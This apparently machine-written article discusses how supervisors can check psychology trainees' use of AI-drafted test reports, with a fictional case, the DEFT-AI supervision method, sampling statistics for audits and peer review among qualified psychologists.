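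Employers partly decide whether clinicians get the time. HealthDay reports that Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, and his colleagues end up correcting the AI notes, which he says miss the emotional tone of a session. He can mostly ignore the software for now, and Kaiser says it doesn't require clinicians to use AI. But he worries that managers will count on the expected savings and book more patients, leaving him with more notes to correct and less time for each. Rebecca Andrews, a physician in Connecticut, raises the same concern in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. If a clinic fills all 6.3 hours with another child's assessment, the psychologist will have a fourth report to check each week and no extra time to do it.

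## How supervision of checking can be organised

A supervisor still reads a trainee's reports before they leave the clinic, but if he uses AI drafts, she may learn little from them about what he understands. He may have worked out a careful sentence about measurement error himself, or the software may have written it and he may have skimmed past it. Before AI, supervisors could often tell from a muddled paragraph what a trainee hadn't understood, but a language model writes fluently whether or not the trainee understands the material.

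Asking a trainee whether he checked the text helps only partly. Trainees may withhold relevant information when supervisors rely on their accounts, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 sources. A trainee may also believe he checked a sentence when he has only read it three times.

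### Comparing the file, the draft and the report

The supervisor can compare three documents: the source data, the unedited AI draft, and the trainee's edited report. She checks the draft against the source data to find its errors, then checks the report against the draft to see what the trainee did about them.

The published teaching case about Elena has a companion case about Jordan, a first-year doctoral student in clinical psychology. His programme uses software that simulates patients for practice. Jordan's simulated patient is Marcus, a 12-year-old with academic and behavioural difficulties. The software drafts an interpretation of the test results that suggests ADHD and possibly a specific learning disorder. Jordan is impressed by how professional the text looks and copies large parts of it into his report. The details in this table are invented.

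| Source data | Untouched AI draft | Jordan's report |
|---|---|---|
| Maths score of 83 | "83, 13th percentile" | Unchanged |
| Hyperactivity T score of 70 from the mother, 54 from the teacher | "Hyperactive at home and at school" | "Hyperactive at home" |
| Inattention T score of 69 from the mother, 67 from the teacher | "ADHD, combined presentation" (inattentive and hyperactive) | Unchanged |
| Marcus missed seven weeks of school last winter | No mention | No mention |
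| Nothing on how long maths has been hard for him | "Possible specific learning disorder" | "Specific learning disorder" |

The supervisor needs all three columns because the last one alone would look like a tidy report. Together, they show that Jordan corrected the false statement about school but kept "combined presentation", although the evidence of hyperactivity now came only from home. That diagnosis may still be defensible, but he hasn't argued for it. He also missed the seven weeks, which could explain the weak maths. By deleting "possible", he added an error that the software hadn't made.

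The supervisor cannot tell from the row with the maths score whether the clinician checked it, because a correct number stays the same either way. She can pick a few sentences he left unchanged and ask him to show her where each one comes from.

The supervisor should begin with the file rather than a word processor's comparison of the draft and the report. The comparison takes seconds, but it marks only what Jordan changed, and the errors he missed are all in the unmarked text.

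She also needs the few lines Jordan wrote before he opened the draft, so she can see whether he dropped a correct idea after reading it. With a real patient, the clinic must decide where to keep all this and for how long, and must keep the unedited draft out of the clinical record.

None of the studies described here has tested this comparison. The closest published proposal is in *Generative AI in psychiatric education* (Zhou, Zhang and Li, 2026), which recommends that supervisors periodically review the logs of trainees' exchanges with AI. A log contains the prompts and the model's answers, but the supervisor would still need the file and the final report to see how the trainee used the answers.

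### One supervision meeting, step by step

DEFT-AI is a method for turning a trainee's use of AI into a teaching conversation. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) proposed it for physicians. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching, and the method ends with a recommendation about the trainee's future use of AI. The blog *Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care* (2026) reworded the supervisor's questions for psychologists. Jordan's meeting about Marcus could go like this.

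The supervisor starts with the diagnosis, asking Jordan what he thinks explains Marcus's difficulties before they look at the draft. Then she asks what he gave the software, what he told it to do, and whether the result changed his mind. Jordan says that Marcus has ADHD and a learning disorder in maths. But the lines he saved before opening the draft are "Attention problems in both settings. Maths weak, missed school?" He had considered the absence but left it out of his answer. He had also uploaded the score forms without his interview notes, so the model had no information about the missed weeks.

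For the evidence step, she asks Jordan which facts support and oppose each conclusion and how he verified the draft. He finds the teacher's score of 54 and sees the problem with "combined". He finds nothing in the file that rules out missed lessons as the reason for the weak maths, and he would have to rule them out before diagnosing a learning disorder. The blog summary also has the supervisor ask how the trainee thinks the AI reached its conclusion. Jordan can only guess at that, so it is more useful to ask which files the software had, which he can answer exactly.

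Abdulnour and colleagues also suggest asking the model to "think out loud" so that the trainee can assess its reasoning. I would be careful with this, because GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists any better at rejecting its wrong advice.

Feedback starts with Jordan's view of his own work. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, apply DEFT-AI to discussions after practice with AI-written medical notes. They suggest that trainees rate their confidence in their review and compare it with the errors they caught. Jordan was sure he had caught everything, but he dealt with only one of three problems in the draft and added a new one. The supervisor points out that he compared sentences about scores with the forms but never went back to the interview.

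She bases her teaching on that pattern. She spends ten minutes on what else can cause a low maths score and has Jordan write down two questions for Marcus's school. Jordan only needs to learn one thing about the software, that it can't include information nobody entered.

The meeting ends with a decision about Jordan's next reports, with options ranging from supervised practice to independent use with self-monitoring. Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish a "centaur", who gives AI defined tasks and keeps the important judgements, from a "cyborg", who works through every step with the AI. They recommend the centaur approach for high-risk work. So for his next five reports, Jordan may let the software draft the background and describe the scores, while he writes the diagnoses and explanations himself.

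### The evidence for DEFT-AI

Abdulnour and colleagues propose this method in a review article and don't base it on a trial. They do cite evidence of the problem, including a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong AI answers to clinical cases. That evidence is a good reason to supervise trainees, but it doesn't show whether this method of supervision works.

Educators have nonetheless adopted DEFT-AI quickly, which shows that they find its questions sensible. An American association of allergy specialists (AAAAI, 2026) recommends the first four steps for teaching its trainees. The University of British Columbia (UBC, 2026) has turned the method into a self-check for medical students, who ask themselves, for instance, whether they could defend their reasoning aloud to a supervisor. A student who trusts a draft too much may well answer yes. Zhou and colleagues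 recommend DEFT-AI for psychiatric education. Raka and colleagues, who built their own framework on it, write that their framework needs empirical validation.

Even the effect of clinical supervision in general is uncertain. Da Silva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a small, statistically non-significant effect on patients' symptoms. But supervision affects symptoms only indirectly, and a supervisor who removes a false diagnosis from a report has done some good even if the patient feels no better.

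### An agreement and a plan

In the published case, Jordan's supervisor explains why the programme uses the software and how it will store students' data. She meets him regularly and reviews everything that counts towards his grade. This is sensible, but Jordan has the software's help with interpretation from his first practice case onwards, so she never finds out what he can do alone. The case is fictional, so it can only illustrate such a plan.

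A stricter plan would begin by writing the limits on AI into the supervision agreement, as the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy recommends. This gives the supervisor a basis for stepping in if a trainee ignores them. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Doctoral Education* adds that programmes should tell supervisors at outside placements about any restrictions. Otherwise Jordan could follow one rule at the university and another at the clinic.

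Under the University of Maryland psychology department's *INTERIM Policy on Generative/Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage for Graduate Students* (2026), students and supervisors discuss permitted uses before a project starts. Students must disclose the model, the prompts and exactly which portions AI produced, check all of those portions for accuracy, and write the first draft of a thesis without AI. They may not upload information that identifies a client. These rules mostly concern research and coursework. For clinical work, the policy refers students to a separate policy for the department's clinic, but the version of 29 April 2026 has the placeholder "INSERT HERE" where that reference should be.

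An agreement for Jordan's work with real patients could be this short:

> Jordan may use the clinic's report software for school referrals, and no other AI tool for patient work. He writes and saves his own interpretation before he opens a draft. He keeps the first draft unedited, with his instructions and a list of the files he uploaded. He tells his supervisor if he has used AI in any other way. She tells him when she uses AI in supervising him. Either may ask to review this agreement at any time.

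The supervisor then adjusts how much she checks:

| Stage | Jordan's work | The supervisor's review | Reason to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Interprets and writes without AI | Reads every report against the file | Sound conclusions on several kinds of referral |
| Full review | Saves his interpretation, then edits an AI draft | Compares file, draft and report every time | He catches several kinds of error, including omissions, and keeps his own correct findings |
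| Sampling | The same | Reads every report, but makes the full comparison only for a random sample and for unfamiliar referrals | None until he qualifies |
| After a serious miss | The same | Full comparison every time, and a second look at earlier reports of the same kind | The cause is clear and later reports show that he has dealt with it |

Sampling applies only to the full comparison. The supervisor still reads and approves every report, because under the ethics code she should make sure that trainees do delegated work competently.

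Published support for the plan is uneven. The Society recommends that clinicians reason independently before they consult AI, and suggests that programmes consider delaying AI notes until trainees can write adequate ones themselves. Clark, Jerskey and Fogler, reviewing AI in neuropsychology training, adapt a supervision model in which trainees progress through levels of motivation, autonomy and professional identity. They use a trainee's level to decide what the trainee may do with AI, and note that neuropsychology programmes have no standard guidelines for this. At UBC, medical students may not use AI scribes independently in their first three years, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent. Like a fixed number of unaided reports, this rule does not account for how quickly each student learns.

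Zhou and colleagues come closest to describing the step from full review to sampling. They propose four levels of oversight: discussing AI output in ordinary teaching sessions, reviewing logs, auditing AI use across whole groups of trainees, and an emergency procedure for harmful recommendations. A programme would run these at the same time, whereas Jordan's plan uses them one after another.

Another proposal is to require humans to edit every AI draft. It comes from a residency pilot described in AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), a summary by an association of ophthalmology professors. A trainee could satisfy that rule by making minor wording changes without checking the interpretation. None of these sources offers tested criteria for relaxing review or for restoring it after a missed error, so those parts of the plan rest on reasoning alone.

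### What a sample of reports can show

Suppose 5% of a trainee's finished reports contain a serious error. If the supervisor picks *n* of them at random, the chance that none has a serious error is 0.95^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error, she must audit 59 reports, since 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.952.

If a supervisor finds no errors in a sample of 30 reports, the trainee's true error rate could still be nearly 10%, because a trainee with that rate would produce 30 clean reports about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by the number of reports.

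| Reports audited | Chance of finding an error if 5% contain one | Highest plausible rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 30 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Many trainees won't write 59 reports in a placement, and an audit of five or ten will reliably detect only very frequent errors. The table also assumes that the supervisor recognises every serious error in the reports she audits. If the errors are omissions and she finds half of them, about the proportion clinicians found in the omissions study described earlier, she needs 119 reports instead of 59.

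A trainee's reports can also be clean because the software's drafts were good. Suppose 5% of the drafts contain one serious error, and the trainee misses half of those errors. Then 2.5% of his finished reports contain one, and he has a 47% chance of producing 30 clean reports in a row (0.975^30). His supervisor might move him to a lighter stage of supervision because the software made few errors. She should therefore also count the errors in the original drafts. If he met two serious errors and caught both, that is weak evidence, but it is evidence about his checking rather than the software's drafting. Since he will meet so few errors, she also needs exercises with planted ones.

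The supervisor should choose the sample of reports to audit after the clinician has finished them, so the clinician can't take special care with those reports. The supervisor may add others that look difficult but has to count these separately, because errors are probably more common in them and including them would make the clinician's overall error rate look too high.

A serious miss doesn't prove that a trainee is careless. A trainee who makes a serious error in only 1% of reports has a 26% chance of making at least one in 30 audited reports. Supervisors should use the return to full review to find the cause of the miss and any similar errors in earlier reports. If trainees experience the review as a punishment, they have a reason to hide how they used the software.

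Sampling also protects few patients directly. If the supervisor makes the full comparison for one report in five, four out of five errors that only this comparison would reveal will go into the record. That may be acceptable for a trainee who rarely leaves errors in reports, which is why full review has to come first.

### Coaching, withholding or auditing

Supervisors would respond differently to Jordan's report on Marcus depending on which of the three views they hold. One who wants to teach checking would coach Jordan to spot omissions, perhaps by giving him two more drafts that each leave out something important from the interview. She would judge her coaching by whether he finds the omissions.

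A supervisor who puts unaided interpretation first would withhold the software until Jordan had explained several children's low maths scores without it. She would care more about whether he could have written the report alone than about how well he edits AI text.

Someone who prefers to change the workflow would ask why the software produced a draft without the interview notes. She would have the clinic require those notes and display Jordan's saved lines next to the draft's conclusion. She herself would check whether people follow these steps and how many errors remain in finished reports.

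Jordan's saved lines show that he had thought of the missed school, so coaching or a changed screen would probably help him more than months without the software. If he hadn't mentioned the absence in them, he would have needed more unaided practice.

### Supervisors who know less about AI

Many trainees handle language models more easily than their supervisors do. According to *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education*, most clinicians trained before these tools existed and report limited confidence in supervising or evaluating reasoning that involves AI. The paper calls for protected time to train these clinicians. The next generation of supervisors may not be much better prepared. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues looked at public material from 25 leading American medical schools and found that two had formally built AI into the core curriculum. None of the AI teaching they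 identified explicitly covered AI scribes.

Abdulnour and colleagues suggest that supervisors and trainees explore the tools together. This suits test reports because Jordan can show his supervisor how the software works while she shows him what a low maths score can mean. Her knowledge of testing is more useful for finding errors than his knowledge of the software, but she should still find out for herself which files the software uses, whether its instructions contain a sample report, and when the vendor changes the model.

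The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy also wants supervisors to learn prompting and to share their own prompts with trainees. It argues that a supervisor who uses AI privately may unintentionally teach trainees to do the same. Maryland's policy is a good example of openness. Its writers disclosed that they had used Claude for one section and printed the prompts in an appendix. OHSU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Graduate Medical Education* (2026), a medical school policy from Oregon, applies to supervising faculty and programme administrators as well as trainees.

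### Supervisors who trust the same draft

A supervisor can also trust a draft too much, especially because someone has already checked it. A sentence that convinced the first checker will often convince her. Suppose Jordan, the clinician who checks first, misses 30% of serious errors. If his supervisor misses 70% of the errors he missed, 21% of all serious errors get past both. If she were equally likely to miss an error whether or not he had caught it, and missed 30% overall, only 9% would.

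She can keep her judgement separate by reading the file and writing down her main findings before she opens the draft or Jordan's report. This takes time, which is one reason to do the full comparison only on a sample once he has shown that he checks well. This method works only if she knows the field well enough to notice what is missing.

### When software rates the trainee

The software in Jordan's case also suggests a grade for him. If it grades his report by comparing it with its own interpretation, he gets the best mark by leaving that interpretation unchanged. Da Silva and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that both train and score people, since trainees may improve partly by learning to fit the system's criteria. In one study they describe, psychotherapy trainees who received AI feedback improved more than earlier trainees had, but AI also scored the improvement.

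The accuracy of such ratings varies with the task. In studies the review covers, AI ratings of therapists' empathy correlated at 0.60 with human ratings, which leaves 64% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.60²). For identifying basic counselling skills, agreement beyond chance was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Both results concern therapy conversations, so they do not show how well software would judge a report on a test battery.

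UBC forbids medical students to use AI to generate workplace assessments. The Society accepts AI data on trainees as a supplement but never as the only basis for decisions about advancement or extra training, partly because biased ratings would further burden trainees who already face discrimination. Software could more safely make simple comparisons for the supervisor, such as listing every percentile in Jordan's report that disagrees with the test manual. The supervisor can verify such a list in a few minutes.

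### Psychologists without a supervisor

Once Jordan qualifies, nobody is required to compare his reports with his drafts. He could monitor himself, but confidence is a poor guide to competence. Da Silva and colleagues cite a trial of therapist training in which participants' confidence rose but was unrelated to independent raters' assessments of their competence.

Two colleagues could instead review each other's work. Every month, each gives the other one randomly chosen report with its source data and the unedited AI draft. The reviewer interprets the data before opening the draft, as a supervisor would, and can use the DEFT-AI questions when the two meet. At 45 minutes per report, reviewing takes each of them nine hours a year, plus the meetings.

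A reviewer who checks 12 of a colleague's reports a year has only a 46% chance of finding a serious error if 5% of that colleague's reports contain one. If five psychologists each submitted one report a month, the group would audit 60 a year. That would be enough to detect an average serious-error rate of 5% across the group, but they would still know little about any one member's rate.

Privacy makes exchanging files harder for psychologists in separate practices. They need permission to share a patient's file or must remove everything that identifies the patient, and the Society warns that the details that make a case specific enough to analyse are often the ones that identify someone. A psychologist who can't arrange an exchange could recheck one of her own reports against the file after a few weeks, though this is a weaker check because she may make the same mistake again.

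Specialty certification provides an occasional outside check, since some boards have candidates submit samples of their clinical work. According to the American Board of Professional Psychology, some of its boards, including those for neuropsychology and rehabilitation psychology, have policies on AI in those samples. But candidates presumably take more care with these samples than with their routine work.

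A peer group can trace errors to the software more easily than a supervisor with a single trainee can. If the same wrong label turns up in reports by three psychologists who use the same software, the software is the likely source. The group can then correct the template or complain to the vendor, and warn other users.
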